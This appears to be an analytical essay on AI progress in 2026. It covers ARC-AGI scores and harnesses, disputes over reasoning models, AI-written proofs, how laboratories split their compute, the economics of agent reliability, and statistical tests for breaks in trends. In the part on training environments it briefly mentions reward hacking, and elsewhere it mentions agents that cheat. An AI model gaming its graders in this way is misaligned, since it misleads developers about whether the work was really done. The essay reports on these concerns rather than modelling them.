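The position of the grey cell in each row sets the row's colour: left gives red, middle gives yellow and right gives green. The first demonstration alone would also fit a rule that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. In the second, all three rows turn green, which rules that out, and all three have the grey cell on the right, which suggests the rule based on position. The other two demonstrations confirm it. The test grid has its grey cells on the right, left and middle, so the answer is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

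People can solve this puzzle from four examples without special knowledge, although the examples don't completely determine the rule. Beger and colleagues mention a program that generates extra examples of the puzzle on wider grids, which it divides into three regions. The program's rule fits all four original examples, but a person would have no reason to infer it from them.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

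The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, took people about 30 seconds per puzzle. Two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

Simon Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of language models' scores on the ARC puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, so four years of larger pretraining runs had added almost nothing. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Reasoning training and inference compute raised scores within months by far more than larger base models had, but OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public puzzles.

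ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids but more complicated rules, which may apply in sequence or depend on one another. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 per puzzle.

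A year later, small offline systems had overtaken them all. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Another entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open model that ran for twelve hours on four modest graphics chips. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes that entry as a system in which several agents independently write and test candidate programs to transform the grids, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. If each chip rents for 75 cents an hour and the run covers 240 puzzles, the cost is about 15 cents per puzzle, roughly the same as a year earlier, when the score was less than a third as high.

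A model that solves puzzles at low cost hasn't necessarily learned efficiently, because its developer can spend heavily on practice before the test. A model can invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a puzzle that Chollet intended as new may be close to one the model has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with leading models, whether or not the developers meant it to. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's usual numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much the data raised its score.

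Beger and colleagues tested whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule. They asked five leading models of early 2026 to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge which examples follow it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 public puzzles, the models drew the right grid 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five further tests only 21% to 58% of the time. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

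These figures understate the models' ability. A model that passes each test 80% of the time, independently, passes all five only 33% of the time. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings, and they didn't give the five tests to people. GPT-5.4 passed 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another but only 146 in both, so inconsistency also caused some of the failures. Still, someone who understood the grey-cell rule could easily draw an input that produces three red rows, so frequent failures at such tasks suggest that the models produced some correct grids without fully understanding the rule.

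### ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver plays short games without any instructions. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and on each turn it can press one of a few keys or select a cell. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. In later levels, it has to combine what it learned in earlier ones. The designers kept most of the games private and made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less.

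The score depends on how many actions the model takes. If people complete a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model gets (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A model can therefore learn a fair amount and still score low. For example, one that completes only the first three of five levels, taking twice as many actions as people on each, scores 10%.

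The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but it tested each game on ten people and required only two of them to finish it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

These scores are from the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's actions back to the game.

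| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
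| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

OpenAI found that the early scores were low partly because the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human players remember their recent reasoning, so the second setup seems the fairer comparison with people. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such differences in settings as long as testers state them and the cost.

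Other harnesses give models much more help. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game similar to those the harness's designers had studied, but left it at 0% on another game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write down each game's rules as a program and test its predictions. Their score of about 99% shows what existing models could do with a good procedure. But the public games are easier, and when the first model did badly on a game, the researchers reran that game with a second model and kept the better score.

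ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives stronger evidence, because the model played private games with only a general method for keeping its memory. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The model's best run on the 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. So by late 2026 a model could learn an unfamiliar game with less experience than a person, though at a much higher price.

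ARC Prize doesn't call this human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings. Outsiders also don't know what Astra trained on. The rise from GPT-5.5's 0.4% in four months could come from general progress, practice on thousands of similar games, or both. AI systems took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1 and six months to pass 99% on ARC-AGI-3. If models score well on each new test only after developers have had time to work on it, then laboratories have become quick at teaching models new types of problem, which doesn't show that models can solve them unaided. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Scores from its first week, obtained with a harness that keeps the model's reasoning, would help show whether models can solve new types of problem before developers have worked on them.

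### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a widely quoted paper arguing that reasoning models fail abruptly when problems become complex enough. They tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few disks and failed almost completely at around ten. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle barely improved their results.

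Alex Lawsen replied that the test itself caused part of the failure. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens per move the answer needs roughly 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. In another puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, the larger versions had no solution, and the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, models wrote it correctly.

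Neither objection explains the failure at ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves and fits within the limit. Accumulated errors might, because a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time finishes such a puzzle 36% of the time, and at 99% it almost never does. That would be a failure of reliability on a familiar problem, which is weak evidence about new types. Writing the program isn't good evidence of generalisation either, because it appears in many textbooks. The Apple result most relevant to new types is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of 31 moves but failed river crossings that take only 11, perhaps because river puzzles of that size are much rarer in its training data.

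Long solutions have since become much less of an obstacle. In late 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk puzzle, which took over a million moves, without an error. They used separate calls to a small model for each move and took votes on the result. This shows that software around a model can remove the limit the Apple researchers found, but it is weak evidence of what one model can do unaided. Astra's play on games it had never seen is better evidence that the trouble with unfamiliar puzzles was not permanent.

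### What the mathematical proofs show

GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. More famous results followed in the autumn. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November.

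The VP ≠ VNP result is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with the rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have many more terms for larger tables, but there is a fast method for computing the determinant. The proof shows that no fast method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

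A model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem, so these results show that models do more than repeat what they have memorised. The results alone don't show whether the proofs needed new ideas or a new combination of known ones. Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova showed in 2016 that one well-known approach to the permanent problem could not work, so applying it more persistently would have failed, but a model could still have combined other known techniques.

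Two further results from the autumn suggest that models can do more than recombine known ideas. For decades, computer scientists had assumed that checking whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps, and that no program could lower the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The saving is useless in practice, but to find it the model had to contradict an assumption made in almost everything written on the subject. Aaronson also reports that the researchers who published a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network said AI had generated all of its main ideas.

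Other cases look more like extensions of what people had done. The committee that accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, said the company had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that searches with AI raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians can combine solutions in which x and y are fractions to get more such solutions, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent ones they need to start from. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies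 pioneered in 2006. They found new examples of a known kind of object, but nobody yet knows whether ranks have a limit.

Mathematics also suits models unusually well, because a proof checker can find one correct proof among many failed attempts. Laboratories announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail to solve. The proofs therefore show that models can go beyond known results, but not how often they do so or how much it costs.

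Over the next few years, mathematicians will be able to judge whether AI proofs contain new ideas by what they do with those proofs. If the methods also solve problems that people had not connected with the original one, it will be hard to call them just combinations of existing tools. Many celebrated human proofs also combine existing tools, so doing this does not show a weakness specific to machines.

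### Toner's two questions

Most useful work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked how far reasoning training would get outside mathematics and programming. Her two questions were where else developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how much improvement in areas with automatic grading carries over to areas without it.

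Automatic grading matters because it removes people from the training loop. A model can then make as many attempts as the developer has compute to run, rather than only as many as the developer can pay experts to judge.

Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. Finding out whether a chemical reaction produces a certain substance, for example, takes a laboratory. A poem that must follow strict rules has no single right answer, but a program can check the rules immediately. She thought developers would try to make more kinds of work gradable by having models judge answers and by learning from whether agents succeed or fail in use. A judging model can be wrong, though, and training would then reward whatever it rates highly.

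She saw some signs of spillover in 2025. Models trained mainly on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes, go back and break a problem into parts, which also helps with other kinds of task. She guessed that developers would find ways to automatically grade a small share of the tasks people want done, and that training on these would generalise well enough for a modest number of hand-picked examples to cover much of the rest. She was unsure whether one set of examples could cover "manage an online business" or whether each small task would need its own.

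Protein design is an encouraging case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, which specialised biology models usually do. In laboratory tests, at least one design for each of the five targets showed evidence of binding. UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs succeeded. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so training directly on their results at scale would be difficult, and some of the skill probably carried over from other training. But specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and OpenAI hasn't published how much biology training the general-purpose models had.

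Choosing experiments is closer to ordinary research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent carried out the work each time. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each problem. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Many people expected this kind of judgement to remain human for longer. However, the tasks end in a measurable result, so a developer could train models on similar ones.

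*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests models on a task without that measurable result. It has models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compares their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human judge. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

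With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The score below chance may therefore be bad luck, and even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test does show that models fall well short of the experts and made no visible progress in three months, though they improved a great deal elsewhere in that time. METR similarly found that models judge philosophical arguments worse than people do.

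So gains have spread furthest to work with results that can eventually be measured, and least to work judged by expert opinion. This fits Toner's guess fairly well, though the remaining problem may be harder than she hoped, because developers can't easily train judgement that they can't measure. But not every unusual task that can be graded has improved suddenly. Scores on WeirdML, a set of odd machine-learning problems, have not accelerated.

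### How many examples people and models need

Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people was mainly about training. By age 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 30 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out what a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution built in, but those would have to make up for an enormous difference.

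A trained model can learn a new task from the material in front of it, as Astra did when it learned a game in half as many actions as people needed. This kind of efficiency is different from learning efficiently during training. Astra's quick learning at the test relied on slow and expensive training, much as an experienced player picks up a new board game faster than a child does. Chollet's definition counts that earlier experience against the model. A company that wants to know whether an agent will cope with next week's unfamiliar task cares more about how quickly the agent learns after training.

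Some researchers use ARC to study the slow kind by training models from scratch on very little data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4o had scored 5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Faisal reports that by December a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a few thousandths of a cent each. The system starts with human ideas about shapes and patterns, which Chollet would count as built-in knowledge.

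These systems do much better on ARC than expected for their size, but nobody has shown that they can learn language or programming from equally little data. Their results make it plausible that better methods could reduce the need for examples. The leading models of 2026 improved without closing the gap in training data.

### Are models matching stored templates?

A sceptical explanation for many of these results is that a model solves a problem by finding the closest match among a vast number of stored templates and filling in the details. On this view, more training adds templates and makes the match closer, and reasoning training adds templates for long chains of thought. People, by contrast, can build a new mental model of the problem and correct it until it fits. If this is right, AI models will do very well on problems close to their training data and fail in strange ways on others.

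The ARC Prize Foundation similarly argued in its ARC-AGI-3 paper that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and exact feedback on whether answers are correct, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. This overstates the difference between models and people. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to check a rule. Nobody got it right when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three quarters did when a rule with the same logic was about the legal drinking age.

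The best reply to the template view is that matching templates and building a model of the problem lie on a continuum, and training rewards whatever works. If building such a model helps to solve the problem, reasoning training should strengthen that tendency too. Slow progress along the continuum can also look like no progress until an AI system is good enough to be useful.

Astra's behaviour in the ARC games supports this reply. In its notes, it recorded where objects were, which actions changed them and what it planned to do next, using a shorthand it had made up for the game. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards and patrols. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. In both cases it was building and correcting a model of an unfamiliar problem,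 which critics had said language models could not do.

A defender of the template view can answer that "guess the rules, test them and revise" is itself a very general template. But using a template that general is most of what the critics meant by reasoning, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how many attempts and how much compute a model needs for unfamiliar problems. Researchers could measure this on problems that people find equally hard, ordered by how little they resemble anything in the model's training data. If the attempts and compute needed rise steeply as the problems become less familiar, the model is still relying on what it has stored. Only the laboratories know their training data well enough to run this test properly.

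## Where laboratories put their compute and effort

Evidence of whether laboratories have moved their effort towards reliability, robustness and generalisation has to come from their budgets, staff and plans instead of test scores, and each of these three sources is incomplete.

| Evidence | Possible sign of a move towards the three qualities | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for pretraining | A smaller share | A smaller share of a growing total can still be more compute |
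| Compute for reinforcement learning | A larger share | The same run teaches new tasks and makes success on old ones more frequent |
| Compute for experiments | More tests of consistency, attacks and unfamiliar tasks | Many experiments only prepare for a larger training run |
| Compute for serving users | More checking and repeated attempts per request | A rise in customers has the same effect |
| Spending on training environments | More environments with varied conditions | The price excludes the compute used to train in them |
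| Staffing | More people working on dependability | AI agents now do part of the research |
| Stated goals | Reliability named as a priority | Announcing a goal costs nothing |

Spending on reliability is hardest to separate from spending on new abilities when a laboratory uses reinforcement learning. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1,000 spreadsheet tasks. On half of them its success rate rises from 60% to 95%, and on the other half from 2% to 40%. The average rises by 36.5 percentage points, of which 17.5 come from greater reliability on tasks the model could already do and 19 from tasks it could barely do before. Because the same run produced both gains, its cost cannot be divided between them.

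### How OpenAI divides its compute

The most detailed outside estimates are for OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work, including what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, in which a laboratory tries things out before committing to a final run.

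Even in 2024, during what Sutskever calls the age of scaling, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than final training runs. A return to research would therefore be hard to detect from spending, because most of the money was already going to research of some kind. That research wasn't necessarily the kind Sutskever wants more of, since a derisking run, for example, is meant to help a larger run succeed.

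Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern. Denain and Wu estimated from the companies' stock-market listing documents that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They had expected higher shares at both, because a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some of the experiments, but only MiniMax fit that expectation.

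These figures are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on final runs, because chips stand idle between experiments and while people fix bugs. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as experiments did, the 10% of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would have bought about 18% of its arithmetic. Denain and Wu also count pretraining and later training as one final run, so their estimate can't show whether compute moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

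The compute used in a final training run can be a misleading measure of how much compute a laboratory uses for development. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected final runs to grow again with OpenAI's next flagship model, once the company had worked out how to scale up post-training productively.

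According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users (inference) in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. Over the same period, its total compute grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. If the R&D share had fallen from 70% to 50%, for example, the compute available for R&D would still have more than tripled.

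### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic leaned further towards research in 2025. Epoch AI, using figures reported by The Information, lists $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of about 60 to 40. The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even if that makes it harder to serve customers (Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises the interview). This suggests that the company still believes in building better models.

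In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports the company's reasoning that allocation shows where developers are focusing and that compute is among the easiest inputs to verify.

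Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. Summaries differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, describes it as safety's share of AI-led R&D, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all AI R&D compute that goes to AI-led work.

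Neither figure is much evidence for or against a shift to reliability. Safety research overlaps with robustness, for instance in work on hidden instructions or on agents that cheat. But most work on making agents dependable at ordinary office tasks probably falls in the other 94%, along with all the work on making them more capable. The snapshot also doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, and it covers only a single week, so it can't show a trend. A second snapshot with the same definitions would be more useful than a more precise version of the first. 박 notes that to trust it, outsiders would need those definitions and the chance to rerun Anthropic's classifier on a random sample of the workloads.

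Staffing has also become harder to interpret. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%, though it did none of the work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were active at once on one internal platform. If a team of five researchers directs several hundred agents, its headcount is a poor measure of how much effort its subject receives.

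Even invited outsiders can publish only part of what they see. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing is a better guide to its goals than most announcements, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. On this reading, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This research goal needs a great deal of compute and isn't specifically about reliability.

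### Training environments and data centres

Spending on training environments is the best indication of what laboratories want their models to do well. An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and a grader, where a model practises by reinforcement learning. In Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories described what developers were buying. Mathematics and coding came first, but demand was growing quickly for business tasks such as filing reports, editing spreadsheets and navigating the customer database Salesforce.

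This is a real change in effort, though mainly towards training on a wider range of tasks, much as Patel had suggested to Sutskever. Practice on spreadsheets should make a model more reliable at them, but whether it helps with a task nobody has simulated depends on how well skills carry over.

Laboratory spending on RL environments is uncertain. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and expected laboratory spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic started from $50 million, that growth would bring its spending to $150–250 million. Both figures may be right, since the first was a plan under discussion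 and the second covers only some suppliers, but neither establishes what Anthropic spent in 2026.

Spending on environments also doesn't guarantee that models get useful practice. Dataconomy (2025) cites Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta, on reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees also named reward hacking as a top concern, along with the difficulty of maintaining quality as more people build tasks. Andrej Karpathy was optimistic about environments but pessimistic about using reinforcement learning to learn from them, so a laboratory could keep buying environments even if it changed its training method.

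All of this is small compared with the cost of compute. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. A billion dollars for environments would be about a twentieth of the 2026 figure.

Commitments for future years are larger still. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports compute commitments of $542–567 billion from the company's October prospectus. She also lists up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX and $125.2 billion in five-year leases for Anthropic Direct, under which partners build and manage data centres for the company. If both are additional to the $542–567 billion, the total is about $800 billion, the figure Mowshowitz also gives.

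Such contracts show that Anthropic expects to need far more computing power, whatever qualities it is trying to improve. We can't tell from them how it will use the chips, because it can switch the same cluster between pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering customers from week to week.

### What reliability is worth to a customer

Laboratories have a strong commercial reason to care about reliability, as the refund agent shows. Suppose an employee spends ten minutes on each request, which costs the shop $5. If an AI assistant drafts the decision, the employee checks it for $1 and, if it is wrong, redoes it by hand for another $5. At 90% accuracy, the average cost is $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.50, so the assistant saves $3.50 per request.

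Now the shop lets the agent decide alone. It saves the full $5 of labour per request, but each wrong decision costs $60 in mistaken payouts, time spent fixing the error and lost custom. At 90% accuracy, errors cost 0.1 × $60 = $6 per request, so the shop is $1 per request worse off than without AI.

| Accuracy | Saving per request with a person checking | Saving per request unattended |
| --- | --- | --- |
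| 90% | $3.50 | −$1.00 |
| 95% | $3.75 | $2.00 |
| 99% | $3.95 | $4.40 |
| 99.9% | $4.00 | $4.94 |

(The figures ignore the price of the AI and assume that the employee catches every mistake.)

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% is worth 45 cents per request to the shop that checks everything and $5.40 to the one that checks nothing. An unattended agent pays for itself when its error rate is below the labour saved divided by the cost of an error, which here is $5/$60, or about 8%. If an error costs $5,000, perhaps because the agent can delete customer records, the limit is 0.1%.

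Predicting an agent's failures can be as valuable to the shop as reducing them. An agent that still handles only 90% of requests correctly, but flags the other 10% and passes them to staff, saves $4.50 per request, slightly more than the unattended agent with 99% accuracy.

So as customers move from assistants to unattended agents, developers can earn much more from the same improvement in reliability. But that incentive could still favour scale, if a larger training run is the cheapest way to cut the error rate from 10% to 1%. Rao also says that customers switch to a new Claude Opus model as soon as it appears because they want the best one, and those sales don't show whether they were paying for greater ability or fewer mistakes.

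### Whether research and scale grow together

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that effort needn't move away from scale, although the second statement of the claim is usually taken to mean that it does. Algorithms have been improving throughout the growth in compute, and faster improvement would probably encourage companies to use more compute.

Better methods can raise the revenue from each unit of compute. Suppose a company decides against a $1 billion training run because it expects the run to bring in only $800 million. If a new method raises the expected revenue to $1.5 billion, the company has a reason to buy the compute.

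Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies a similar idea to research, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is R&D compute. Researchers supply ideas and need compute to test them, so each input makes the other more useful. If labour quadruples while compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. Each extra unit of compute also becomes 2.1 times as valuable, so the laboratory should buy more. At constant prices, it should keep buying until compute has quadrupled too, which makes progress four times as fast.

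METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half once the extra compute is properly credited, whatever the exact formula. That conclusion assumes that research needs a lot of compute. If AI researchers can find good methods through small experiments, labour could grow much faster than compute without a shortage of compute holding research back.

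Growth in customers can also lead developers to use more compute for training. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, developers can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference. Suppose ten times the training allows one-tenth of the inference. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each instead, cutting its total from 101 to 20. With this trade-off, total compute is lowest when the two are equal. If the number of requests then rises a hundredfold, the amount of training compute that minimises the total rises tenfold. OpenAI's roughly even split is close to this optimum, although the company may have arrived at it for other reasons.

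Anthropic's record supports the argument for increasing total compute, but not for making every training run larger. Its spending on compute more than quadrupled in a year. Yet Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that better methods can partly replace a larger final run. The leading laboratories have clearly shifted effort towards reinforcement learning, office tasks and agents, but there is no sign that they have moved away from raw resources.

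### Safe Superintelligence's bet

Sutskever's own company chose instead to find the idea first and then scale it up. Before its deal with Nvidia in July 2026, it had raised $7 billion, less than OpenAI was expected to spend on R&D compute in 2025. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) notes that it had no revenue and that 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Under Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's compute needs about 6.6 times as much research labour to keep up, and Sutskever's company has far less of both. Its strategy makes sense only if some ideas are worth so much more than others that total research labour is a poor measure of how much progress a laboratory can make.

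The July deal is due to increase compute tenfold within 12 months, and press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. Nvidia agreed after a rare look at the secret research, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). Its agreement is some evidence that the research is promising, though Nvidia also gained a customer that had mainly used Google's chips.

The latest reports date from late August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be near. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) collected clues, including a post by Martin Casado, a partner at one of SSI's investors, who wrote that he had just gained access to a new model he did not name and that it would be the year's most important release. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, wrote that the product was meant to overcome current models' limited memory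 and adapt to each user in real time.

If so, it would target the weakness Sutskever described in 2025, that models don't learn on the job as people do. The company had still published no research at that point. The useful test of such a product would be how much the model improves after a week at an unfamiliar job, compared with a rival given the same time and compute.

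## Testing whether a trend has broken

To tell whether AI progress has sped up or slowed down, a forecaster needs a measured trend and a way to decide whether its slope changed at some date. Budgets and hiring show only where laboratories put their effort. Testing for a change is hard because there are few models to measure, each measurement is uncertain, and people usually start testing only after seeing what looks like a break on a graph.

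### One line or two joined segments

Suppose the best scores on some index in five successive years are 100, 106, 112, 124 and 136. The best-fitting straight line rises by 9 points a year. It is 2.4 points too low in the first and last years, 3.6 too high in the middle year and 0.6 too high in the other two. The squares of these errors add up to 25.2. Two line segments that meet in the middle year, rising by 6 points a year before it and 12 after it, fit every score exactly.

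The two candidates have these formulas:

one line: y = a + b × t

two joined segments: y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

T is the date of the break. The last term is zero before T and grows steadily afterwards, so c is the change in slope. If c is zero, the second formula is the same as the first, so the best pair of segments can't fit worse than the best single line. With noisy scores, it will almost always fit better, even if the true rate of progress never changed.

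The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for every quantity that the analyst estimates from the data:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n)

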